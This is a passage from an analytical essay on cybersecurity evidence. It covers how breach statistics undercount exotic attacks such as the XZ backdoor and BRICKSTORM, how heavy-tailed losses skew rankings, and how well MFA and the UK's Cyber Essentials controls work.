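Hylender and colleagues place most of the report's exploited vulnerabilities under the first heading. Exploitation began 31% of breaches excluding staff errors and insider misuse, or about 28% of all breaches. If three-quarters of those breaches involved a supplier's product, they would make up about 21 of the 48 percentage points. The total would include a breach at an organisation that had failed to install a Microsoft patch for two years. Much of the year's 18-point rise may therefore be the same increase in exploitation, counted a second time.

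Narrower definitions give far smaller numbers. Mandiant counts a case as "third-party compromise" when an attacker breaks into one organisation and uses that access to reach others. These cases made up 5% of its 2025 investigations with a known entry point. Mandiant lists software tampering separately, among several minor methods that together account for no more than 13%.

The 48% is still a useful measure of how often an organisation's security depends on somebody else's product or conduct. Hylender and colleagues blame many of the well-known cloud cases of 2025 on missing MFA, credentials that nobody had replaced, and excessive privileges. In one set of suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months, and only 23% of suppliers had fixed all their MFA gaps.

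### Did defences or luck stop the XZ back door?

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door. The back door would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on some Linux systems through SSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely.

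The back door lasted about five weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing database software, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced this, along with an odd error he remembered from an earlier test, to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the back door was in test editions of Debian and Fedora, two major versions of Linux, but not in the stable editions that most servers run.

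No security review or scanner had found anything, and Freund said that his discovery had depended on many coincidences. One automated check did raise an alarm, but a Fedora developer believed it was an ordinary bug and worked with Jia Tan to make it go away. People who think the defences worked can point out that Freund was able to inspect the code, and that Linux distributions try out new software in test editions to catch problems like this.

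His luck may matter less than it seems, because he was not the only person who could have noticed. Suppose 2,000 engineers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting the delay in a given month. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

Each possible discovery would be an accident, but somebody would probably make one. The numbers are invented, though, and the calculation depends on the delay, which was the attacker's mistake. A faster back door would have given those engineers much less to notice. The timing was also lucky, since Fedora's next stable release was due in April.

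Other cases are better evidence of deliberate detection, though it often came late. In December 2020 the security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds campaign after its staff questioned an unfamiliar phone registered for an employee's MFA. The tampered updates had been in circulation since March. In 2026 attackers altered files on the servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, for only five to ten minutes at a time. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) reports that monitoring software on two customers' machines recorded the attack on 28 May, but both had set it to log suspicious activity without blocking it. One of them raised the alarm ten days later, and researchers did not catch the server distributing a malicious file until 16 July.

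Detection can be much faster when somebody checks every new release. On 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious version of a package for Tensorlake, a cloud service, about 11 minutes after it appeared on npm, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times in those 11 minutes. A company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it, but would also have stayed exposed for an extra day whenever a release fixed a flaw that attackers were already using.

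Anyone who built XZ directly from the project's public code would have got a version in which the back door never switched on, because Jia Tan had put a crucial part of the attack only in the packaged release. A short wait before installing the release would not have helped, because the back door went unnoticed for weeks.

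## How many sophisticated attacks do breach statistics miss?

Luck helped to expose the XZ back door, and the SolarWinds campaign went unnoticed for months. Other such attacks have probably never been detected, so breach statistics can't include them. This is a serious objection to the claim that most breaches are mundane. But many mundane attacks are missing from the statistics too, so the strength of the objection depends on how much more often exotic attacks go uncounted.

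### From an attack to a percentage

According to Tony Martin-Vegue's appendix to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an attack appears in the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, the record meets Verizon's standards, and the case reaches one of the organisations that contribute data.

Criminals might log in to one law firm's network with a bought password and run ransomware. A foreign intelligence service might use a secret flaw in another firm's firewall to read the partners' email.

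The first case will probably reach Verizon, because the firm can't miss a ransom note and will probably call an insurer or an investigator, either of which may contribute cases. The second firm may never notice the attack. If it notices only after the firewall's logs have expired, it may be unable to show that anyone took data, and Verizon would then count the case as an incident, not a breach. If the victim is a defence ministry, the case may be classified, so the people who know about it can't report it. Some espionage against sensitive targets may still be counted, because Verizon's contributors include a US defence counterintelligence agency.

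Counting only successful attacks has the opposite effect. MFA and patching stop many mundane attempts, but zero-days have no patch yet, so exotic attacks are probably a larger share of breaches than of attempts.

A case can also be in the data but missing from the ranking of first steps. Like Mandiant, Verizon leaves breaches with an unknown entry point out of its vector percentages, though it still counts them in its total. Applying the ranking to all breaches therefore assumes that the unknown cases resemble the known ones.

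That assumption can matter a lot. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) reports that the vector was unknown in 34% of Mandiant's 2024 investigations, and that exploits accounted for 34% of the rest. Exploits were therefore the vector in at least about 22% of all cases (0.66 × 0.34). If every unknown case had also begun with an exploit, the figure would be 56%. The true figure is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but the published percentage for exploits doesn't show how wide the range is.

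### Intruders who stay quiet

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, but for espionage it was 122 days. Part of the difference is that extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, while spies benefit from staying hidden. In 14% of investigations, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom note, after a median of seven days.

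Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, is an extreme case. CISA (2024) and its partner agencies reported in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. It logged in through valid accounts and used the administrative tools already on those systems, a practice called living off the land, which leaves little malware to detect.

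Salt Typhoon, another group with links to China, spies on telecommunications companies. Mandiant investigated a group whose activity generally matches Salt Typhoon's. The intruders exploited flaws in routers and VPN gateways, then used the devices' own diagnostic functions to copy the traffic passing through them. Some of that traffic contained unencrypted passwords, which the intruders used to move further into the network. They also created administrator accounts on the devices to keep their access. Such devices lack monitoring software and often go for long periods without a restart or an update.

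The nearly 400-day intrusions that Mandiant found on network devices involved a back door called BRICKSTORM. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to suspected Chinese groups and describes how they avoided detection. From a network device, the intruders often moved to the system that managed the victim's virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). In at least two cases they copied virtual machines that held important credentials. They could then read files from the copy's disk without switching it on, so its security software never ran. In several cases the intruders had already deleted BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups.

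The investigators usually couldn't establish how these intruders had got in. At least one used a zero-day. Some of the others may have too, but Mandiant can't count those cases as exploits in its percentages without evidence of the entry point.

Late discovery alone can also keep a case out of an annual report. An intrusion that began in March 2025 and went undetected for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, would be discovered in April 2026, probably too late for that year's Verizon report. Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

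Dwell times can't show how many intrusions go undetected, because they come only from intrusions that somebody found. Suppose spies break into 100 companies and all 100 find out, after a median of 122 days. The published figure would be the same if only 30 found out, after the same median delay, and the other 70 never did.

A quiet intrusion can also be mundane. According to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024), Volt Typhoon entered through flaws in routers, firewalls and VPNs, and relied heavily on stolen administrator credentials to keep its access. Using stolen credentials is mundane, and so is exploiting any flaw that already had a patch. The North Korean IT workers among Mandiant's insider cases needed no secret flaw, yet the median dwell time in their cases was also 122 days. CL0P, by contrast, used a zero-day against Oracle's customers and then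 emailed them about it. Breach statistics therefore probably undercount espionage more consistently than they undercount exotic techniques.

### Does mandatory reporting fill the gap?

A government could try to get better numbers by requiring victims to report. The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as water, transport and healthcare, to report any incident with "a significant impact on the continuity" of the service.

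Ali and Hicks, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, used freedom of information requests to find that regulators received 30 cybersecurity reports in 2024. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks suggest that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents. This estimate is rough because the NCSC also deals with organisations that the regulations don't cover. The 30 reports also include some double counting, since five of the seven from Scottish health boards concerned the same breach at a supplier.

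The kinds of attack differed even more than the numbers. All five of the cyberattacks that met the reporting threshold in English healthcare were ransomware. Of the 14 real attacks that CISA described in its 2024 advisories, five were espionage and five were ransomware. Neither group is a fair sample, because CISA chooses which attacks to publicise and the UK rules base reporting on disruption, which copying email does not cause. A hospital would apparently not have had to report a foothold like Volt Typhoon's until the intruders used it to interrupt a service. A bill that the UK government introduced in November 2025 would widen the definition to events "capable of having" an adverse effect, which might cover such a foothold.

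Even a complete count of incidents would not separate mundane attacks from exotic ones. The English health department had no record of how the ransomware groups got in. The water regulator for England and Wales knew of eight cyber incidents, five of them below the reporting threshold, but refused on national security grounds to say what kind they were.

### Why exotic attacks can look too common

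Other biases make exotic attacks look more common than they are. Security companies have a commercial reason to write about advanced attackers, because they sell protection against them. Two of the six long articles in Mandiant's 2026 report are mainly about espionage groups, yet BRICKSTORM appeared in only 1.2% of its investigations. Espionage may well deserve more space than its frequency suggests, but a reader could easily conclude that it is common. Publicity can also affect the statistics, because Verizon collects cases in bulk from large public espionage campaigns.

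Victims also have a reason to call an attack sophisticated, since it makes them sound less negligent. Microsoft, for example, emphasised the resources of the state behind an intrusion that began with a guessed password. This incentive has little effect on Verizon's figures, which record what the attacker did, but it could badly distort a survey. Suppose 1% of companies have suffered an exotic attack and all of them know it, while 5% of the others wrongly describe an ordinary attack as exotic. About 6% of companies would then report an exotic attack, and five out of six of those reports would be wrong.

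Surveys of losses have a similar problem. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines how researchers estimate the total cost of cybercrime, typically by adding up the losses that respondents report and scaling the sum up to the whole population. If 500 companies reply out of 100,000, each answer counts 200 times. One company that claims a loss of $10 million therefore adds $2 billion to the estimate, and nobody checks whether the claim is true. A company can't report a negative loss either, so nothing offsets a large exaggeration. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that a minority of very large answers dominated most surveys, and that one or two responses sometimes made up more than half of an estimate. In their slides, they concluded that they had "no faith in any of these estimates".

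The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. The Computer Security Institute sent its 2010/2011 survey to 5,412 security practitioners and got 351 replies, or about 6%. A better survey could reduce most of these errors, but it couldn't count intrusions victims don't know about.

Breach statistics miss small mundane attacks for different reasons. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation also suffered a loss, so it doesn't count ransomware that affects only somebody's home laptop. A small company that finds an intruder in one mailbox may reset the password and tell nobody. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public.

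### Correcting the count

The effect of unequal detection is easy to calculate if one is willing to guess the inputs. Suppose 5% of observed breaches are exotic, and that victims detect 30% of exotic breaches but 90% of mundane ones. Out of 1,000 observed breaches, 50 are exotic and 950 mundane. The true numbers are then

50 / 0.30 ≈ 167 exotic and 950 / 0.90 ≈ 1,056 mundane,

so exotic breaches make up 167 out of 1,223, or about 14%. That is nearly three times the observed share, but still a small minority.

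For exotic breaches to be half of all breaches, mundane ones would have to be 950 / 50 = 19 times as likely to be detected. If victims detect 90% of mundane breaches, they would have to detect fewer than 5% of exotic ones.

The factor of 19 depends on the 5%, which is as much a guess as the detection rates. By the earlier rough calculation, about 7% of Verizon's breaches began with zero-days if zero-days made up 22% of the exploitation cases, 16% if about half, and 23% if three-quarters.

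| Exotic share of observed breaches | True exotic share if mundane breaches are 3 times as likely to be detected | Detection ratio at which exotic breaches would be half the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 19 |
| 7% | 18% | 13 |
| 16% | 36% | 5.3 |
| 23% | 47% | 3.3 |

If exotic attacks make up 23% of recorded breaches and are detected a third as often as mundane ones, they would account for almost half of all breaches. Knowing how many exploitation cases were zero-days would therefore help settle the question as much as knowing how many intrusions go unnoticed.

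The calculation also assumes that every detected breach reaches the statistics. Suppose that only 10% of detected mundane breaches do, because small companies deal with most of them alone, but 60% of detected exotic breaches do, because the victims call in specialists. Then 9% of all mundane breaches and 18% of all exotic ones enter the data, so if exotic breaches make up 5% of the data, their true share is only about 2.6%. For all breaches everywhere, it isn't clear whether the true share is higher or lower than the observed one. For serious breaches at large organisations, which usually do call in investigators, the first calculation is probably more accurate.

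Several kinds of evidence could narrow these guesses. For example, companies already hire testers, known as red teams, to break into their systems. These testers could use mundane methods at some companies and exotic ones at others, and record how often the defenders notice.

Old backups are another source. Yoder and colleagues report that some of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by scanning theirs. Scanning the backups of a random sample of organisations would show how many of those infected had not known. But it would find only malware that somebody had already identified, and the result for one campaign might not apply to another. The SolarWinds attackers sent the same back door to thousands of customers, so FireEye's discovery helped to expose the other victims. Yoder and colleagues saw no malware sample or control domain that the BRICKSTORM intruders had used against more than one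 victim, so each discovery was less useful for finding the next.

Investigators could also estimate the total with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose companies' own security teams find 60 espionage intrusions in a year, government agencies separately find 40, and 8 are on both lists. The agencies found 8 of the companies' 60, or about 13%. If they found the same share of all intrusions, the total is 40 × 60 / 8 = 300. Together, the two groups found 92 intrusions, or about 31% of the total. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If both groups tend to catch the same clumsy intruders, the true total is higher than the estimate.

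British officials who can see both the regulators' reports and the NCSC's case files could try this now for disruptive attacks, but for espionage they would first need reports that the 2024 rules did not require.

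## Does the ranking change when breaches are weighted by losses?

Even corrected counts give every breach the same weight. A break-in to one mailbox counts as much as the attack on Change Healthcare, which cost its owner about $3 billion. Anyone deciding which attacks to worry about also needs to know what they cost.

### Frequency times mean loss

The expected loss from a method is the number of breaches it causes in a period multiplied by the mean loss per breach. If 95 mundane breaches cost an average of $0.2 million each and 5 exotic ones cost an average of $4 million each, the mundane breaches cost $19 million in total and the exotic ones $20 million. The exotic breaches then rank first by total loss, although the mundane ones rank first by count.

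This correction can be combined with the one for undetected attacks:

loss odds = observed odds × detection ratio × severity ratio.

The observed odds are the number of exotic breaches on record for each mundane one. The detection ratio is how many times as likely victims are to notice a mundane breach as an exotic one, and the severity ratio is the mean exotic loss divided by the mean mundane loss. With observed odds of 5 to 95 and a detection ratio of 3, the two kinds of attack cost the same in total when the severity ratio is about 6.3:

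(5 / 95) × 3 × 6.3 ≈ 1.

The earlier guesses about zero-days put exotic attacks at 7%, 16% or 23% of recorded breaches. If the share is 7%, the average exotic breach must cause 4.4 times the loss of the average mundane one for exotic attacks to account for a quarter of all losses. The ratio falls to 1.8 if the share is 16%, and to 1.1 if it is 23%.

The formula assumes that an undetected breach costs as much as a detected one, which is doubtful. A company that never finds its intruder pays no investigators, shuts down no systems and gets no fine. If undetected breaches cost nothing, the detection ratio no longer matters, and exotic attacks that make up 5% of recorded breaches would need a severity ratio of 19 to match mundane attacks in total losses. But undetected spying can also be expensive. A rival might use a stolen design to win a contract years later, and the victim would never connect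 the lost contract with a breach.

### A few events dominate the total

The severity ratio is hard to estimate because losses are heavy-tailed, so a few events account for much of the total. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal records, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. They found that above about 70,000 records, the chance that a breach exposes at least *V* records is proportional to *V*^−0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent.

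Under this pattern, breaches ten times as large are only about five times as rare. Breaches in each tenfold size range therefore expose about twice as many records in total as those in the range below, and the few largest breaches account for most of the total. The largest in the data, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million records.

If the pattern continued without limit, the mean would be infinite. The number of records is finite, so the true mean is too, but the average of any sample keeps jumping as larger breaches occur. One would also expect about 2.6 times as many lost records over a period twice as long, even if breaches were no more frequent.

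This makes it easy to see a trend that isn't there. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) modelled a popular public dataset after several widely publicised breaches and found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased.

Both papers measured breaches by the number of records exposed, and costs rise more slowly than that number. If cost grew with the square root of the records exposed, for example, the tail exponent for cost would be 1.4 instead of 0.7, and the mean cost would be finite.

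The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, has newer estimates of dollar losses in its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), based on public sources such as company filings and lawsuits. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, about 23 times the median. Five percent of losses exceeded $32 million.

Cyentia's researchers had earlier found that losses fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A lognormal curve with the 2025 median and 95th percentile would put about 78% of all losses in the costliest 5% of incidents, and more than half in the costliest 1%. (This is approximate, because the real data have an extra bulge of small losses, mainly from accidental disclosures.)

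A small sample from such a distribution gives a very poor estimate of the mean. Imagine that 99% of breaches cost $100,000 and 1% cost $100 million, whatever the attacker's method. The true mean is about $1.1 million for mundane and exotic breaches alike. An analyst who has only five exotic cases has a 95% chance of seeing none of the large ones, in which case she will estimate the mean exotic loss at $100,000, about one-eleventh of the true mean. If her sample includes at least one large breach, her estimate will be at least $20 million, about 18 times the true mean.

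Larger samples can also mislead. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* reported that losses had not increased over 20 years. Three years later, the institute reported that the median loss had risen fifteen-fold since 2008, from $190,000 to $2.9 million. The two reports may have measured the change differently, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

### Which methods led to the largest losses?

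The most useful public figures on loss by method come from the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020). It covers 103 events from 2015 to 2019, each with a loss of at least $20 million or at least 20 million exposed records. The researchers found loss figures for 74 of them, totaling $18 billion. They recorded every method they could confirm for each event, so the rows below overlap.

| Method | Events | Losses in those events |
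|---|---|---|
| Credential attacks | 46 | $10 billion |
| Back doors | 31 | $9 billion |
| Web application attacks | 25 | $2 billion |
| Exploits of known vulnerabilities | 22 | $8 billion |
| Ransomware | 21 | $4 billion |
| Phishing or pretexting | 18 | $0.8 billion |

Credential attacks rank first by both number of events and losses. Known vulnerabilities appeared in slightly fewer events than web application attacks, but those events cost about four times as much. The 17% of events that involved phishing or pretexting accounted for only 4% of the losses.

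The Cyentia Institute concluded that even the largest events "still point back to the basics", and suggested that faster patching might have avoided half of all the costs. This is too strong, because patching alone would not have stopped NotPetya, which accounted for $3.5 billion of the losses. The institute probably counted NotPetya under both known vulnerabilities and credential attacks. Sorting events by how the attack began would move that $3.5 billion to the exotic side, because NotPetya began with a tampered software update.

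State-affiliated groups carried out 20 of the 103 events but caused 43% of the losses, or $7.8 billion. Not all of their attacks were exotic, so this figure doesn't show that sophisticated attacks do the most damage. It probably includes the mundane breach at Equifax, which cost $1.7 billion in this dataset.

The 43% state share also depends heavily on two cases. Without NotPetya, it would be about 30%. The largest loss was Facebook's $5.1 billion from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which wasn't a break-in but a case of an app developer passing on users' data. Without that case, the state share would be about 60%.

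The Cyentia Institute also studied the 50 largest incidents that spread to other organisations (*Information Risk Insights Study*, 2021). Credential attacks played a part in half of them, and those 25 incidents accounted for 68% of the losses. Compromises of the software supply chain cost $7.4 billion, roughly 43% of the total and more than any other way of spreading the damage. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some of the costliest incidents must have involved both kinds of attack, and their losses are counted in both figures. Many of these incidents probably also appear in the 2020 study, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

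The 2020 study found no figure for lost competitive advantage in any of its 103 events. This probably leaves out losses from espionage, since people steal a company's designs mainly to gain an advantage over it. Both studies also selected events for their size, so they can't show what an ordinary breach costs.

### What insurers and the FBI record

Insurers see more ordinary cases. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer, reports that most of its 2025 claims involved business email compromise, in which criminals get into or imitate a company's email account, or funds transfer fraud, in which they trick someone into sending money to the wrong account. The sample covers more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. The loss figures for these two types of attack come from Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Ransomware's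 share of claims comes from Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026), and the average cost of a ransomware claim, £202,000 (about $270,000), comes from Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026).

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Average loss | Loss per 100 claims of all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 31% | $27,000 | $0.8 million |
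| Funds transfer fraud | 27% | $141,000 | $3.8 million |
| Ransomware | 21% | about $270,000 | about $5.7 million |

Weighting by loss reverses the order. Ransomware accounted for about a fifth of the claims but nearly half of the losses, so the average ransomware claim was well above the £87,000 average for all claims.

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 policy years, comes closer to ranking attack vectors by loss. Email attacks began 52% of the insurer's claims, but attacks through remote access services were the most expensive, averaging $433,000. The average for all claims was $221,000, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. If both averages cover the same claims, remote access would account for half of all losses if it began about 26% of claims.

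Attackers got in through remote access in 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims. Most of those claims involved VPNs, which attackers can enter with a stolen password, a known flaw or a zero-day. The reversal is therefore better evidence of the value of protecting VPNs than of how mundane and exotic attacks compare.

The order of these crimes is reversed in the FBI's figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, and 3,611 complaints of ransomware, with losses of $32 million. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000 for business email compromise and about $9,000 for ransomware.

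The ransomware figure is far too low. The FBI notes that it normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, that some victims report no loss, and that it omits cases reported directly to field offices. If each of the 3,611 complaints had cost $508,000, At-Bay's average for ransomware, the total would be about $1.8 billion, much closer to the figure for email compromise but still below it.

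The FBI's average for email compromise is also several times Coalition's, probably because the FBI includes fraudulent transfers and Coalition counts them separately. The FBI's total includes some frauds that aren't breaches, since a criminal can send a convincing invoice from a lookalike address without entering anyone's systems. Even so, email compromise fraud is almost entirely mundane, and it costs a great deal.

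Insurance data are weakest on the largest losses. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 98% of the 10,402 claims came from organisations with revenue below $2 billion. Among claims with a usable cost figure, 24% of those from larger companies reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of those from smaller ones. The larger companies supplied under 3% of these claims but 46% of those above $5 million. An insurer with few large clients could therefore miss many of the largest losses.

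Policies also have limits, so a payout can be much smaller than the loss. Many exclude acts of war, and insurers and their customers have disputed whether that exclusion applies to attacks like NotPetya. Limits and exclusions could both make payouts understate exotic losses more than mundane ones, because states carry out many of the exotic attacks.

A claim also covers only the policyholder's loss. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes how the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover affected the wider British economy. Some customers insure against a supplier's failure. Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that such claims made up 15% of the value of large cyber claims in the first half of 2025, up from 6% in 2024. But these claims include technical faults as well as attacks, so the increase doesn't measure supply-chain intrusions.

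### Are exotic breaches costlier?

None of these sources gives the mean loss for exotic breaches. The closest substitute is a comparison of losses by type of attacker. Among the Cyentia Institute's largest events, the median loss was $114 million in attacks by state-affiliated groups and $30 million in attacks by organised criminals, a ratio of 3.8. With a detection ratio of 3, a severity ratio of 3.8 would put total exotic losses below mundane ones if exotic attacks made up 5% or 7% of recorded breaches, and well above them at 16%. The severity ratio is weak evidence, though, because it compares attackers instead of methods, uses medians instead of means, and covers only events that were already extreme.

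There is also reason to expect a ratio closer to 1. Maillart and Sornette inferred from the distribution of breach sizes that once attackers have compromised an organisation, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If so, the loss depends mainly on what the victim holds, as it did at Equifax and Change Healthcare.

The victim's response may also affect the size of the loss. Among the largest events, those with signs of a bungled response had a median loss of $109 million, compared with $39 million for the rest. Part of this gap may arise because very costly breaches attract the journalists and legislators who uncover bungling.

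The case for ranking exotic attacks higher depends more on how many victims a supply-chain intrusion can reach than on the loss per victim. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. One such attack per decade would average $1 billion a year, about a third of the business email compromise losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

An exotic attack once a decade would have to cost about $30 billion to match that fraud. The largest loss in the Cyentia Institute's 2022 dataset was $12 billion, so past losses are a poor guide to how likely a $30 billion attack is.

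## Do basic security controls prevent most compromises?

A mundane attack has a standard defence by definition, but the defence may fail or the victim may never put it in place. Breach reports can't settle how often the defence works, because they count breaches. That requires comparing organisations or accounts that have a control with similar ones that don't. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), matches each common type of attack to a control and cites Verizon's data as evidence that basic practices "still provide the most effective defense", but those data have the same limitation.

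### Three versions of 99.9%

The most famous figure for any security control is 99.9%, for multi-factor authentication (MFA). Microsoft's *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* (August 2019) stated that MFA can block over 99.9% of account compromise attacks, but did not explain how this was measured. Slaw's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication Blocks 99.9% of Account Takeover Attacks* (2019) applied the figure to automated attacks, but also quoted Microsoft's Alex Weinert as saying that an account with MFA was "more than 99.9% less likely to be compromised". Windows Central's *Microsoft* (2020) reported that 99.9% of the compromised accounts Microsoft tracked did not use MFA.

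These are three different quantities: the share of attacks that fail, the difference in risk between two groups of accounts, and the share of victims who lacked MFA. The third depends heavily on how many people use MFA. If 10% of accounts had MFA and it gave no protection, 90% of compromised accounts would still lack it.

Microsoft staff later published a proper estimate in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). They studied commercial accounts, the kind employers and universities give their staff, starting with those that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs of a sample of sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in. The team then used random samples of all accounts to scale up the results, a method epidemiologists use for behaviour that people underreport, such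 as drug use.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises confirmed by reviewers | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated compromises among all accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071, or about 99.2%. Meyer and colleagues also point out that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure. About 99% of accounts without MFA did too, so the 99.99% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

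In this study, 99.17% of compromised accounts lacked MFA, slightly below the earlier 99.9%. This doesn't mean that MFA had become less effective. The estimates imply that about half of all accounts had MFA in 2022. Meyer and colleagues report that adoption had grown by more than 400% since 2019, so if they mean the share of accounts, it was at most about 10% in 2019. With 10% adoption, a 99.9% share of victims without MFA corresponds to a risk reduction of

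1 − (0.1 / 10) / (99.9 / 90) ≈ 99.1%,

almost exactly the 2022 result.

The weakest part of the study is how it scales up its results to the whole population. Each confirmed compromise without MFA stands for about 466, but each one with MFA stands for only 39, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With equal weights, the same reviews would give a reduction of about 91%. The study would also miss an attacker who got past MFA without doing anything suspicious.

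A second test in the same paper is smaller but more convincing. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 with MFA where attackers had tried to log in with the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. It failed 1.66% of the time when the code came by text message, and just under 1% of the time when the user had Microsoft's authenticator app. The attackers already had the right password, so the result doesn't depend on which accounts they chose to attack.

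MFA is less effective against attackers who target a particular person. In a 2019 study of Google's consumer accounts by Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, as summarised by Meyer and colleagues, login challenges and MFA stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Targeted attacks therefore succeeded about six times as often as bulk phishing. According to Microsoft's *Your password doesn’t matter—but MFA does!* (2019), attackers mostly get past a second factor by phishing for it in real time or by hijacking the channel that delivers it.

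### Do certified firms make 92% fewer claims?

The UK government makes a similar claim for the five controls required for certification under its Cyber Essentials scheme: firewalls, secure configuration, control over user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. According to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a post by NCSC official Anne W, the idea for the scheme came from investigations of attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and the investigators judged that at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

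NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the scheme's designers had in mind only attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. This is close to the definition of a mundane attack. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, claims much broader protection, against "almost all cyber threats".

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. In a second study, in 2019, 137 vulnerabilities applied to at least one of the small firms examined. The controls fully mitigated 69% of them, partly mitigated 29% and did not mitigate 1.5%.

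Neither study involved real attackers. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, object that the 2019 study assumed firms would install patches promptly, which they often don't. A study that starts from known flaws and assumes everyone patches them is bound to find that patching works. The 2019 study also drew its flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

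Ministers prefer to cite data on insurance claims. Anne W writes that certified organisations are "92% less likely" to make a claim than those without a certificate, and attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. She doesn't give the number of policies or claims. The figure has risen quickly. It was 60%, for small and medium-sized firms, in NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), and 80% a year later. Pye Tait describes the comparison group for the 80% figure as organisations with the same policy but no certificate.

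Claims on this policy are a narrow measure of harm. The free cover goes only to organisations with turnover below £20 million, and it pays at most £25,000. It excludes cyber fraud and electronic theft of money, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. Such fraud was common among Coalition's claims. Some certified firms have larger policies elsewhere and might claim on those instead.

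The government knows which organisations hold certificates, so it could run a better test by checking how many of them later reported an incident. But in *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said that the government did not hold data on this, and then cited the 92%.

### Would careful firms have been safer anyway?

Firms that get certified differ from those that don't, and this could explain much of the gap in claims. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms 5%, with or without a certificate. If every certified firm is careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, uncertified firms will make claims at an average rate of 3.8%. Certified firms will then make 74% fewer claims, even though the certificate has no effect.

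Pye Tait's surveys suggest that the two groups differ. Scheme users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never had a certificate. Users also rated how far they would have put the controls in place anyway, giving between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for the five areas. They may be overestimating this. If they are right, certification added little, though the controls may still be protecting them.

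The comparison can also understate the controls' effect, because many uncertified firms have the same controls. Pye Tait cites a 2023 survey in which 20% of businesses reported having all five, far more than had certificates.

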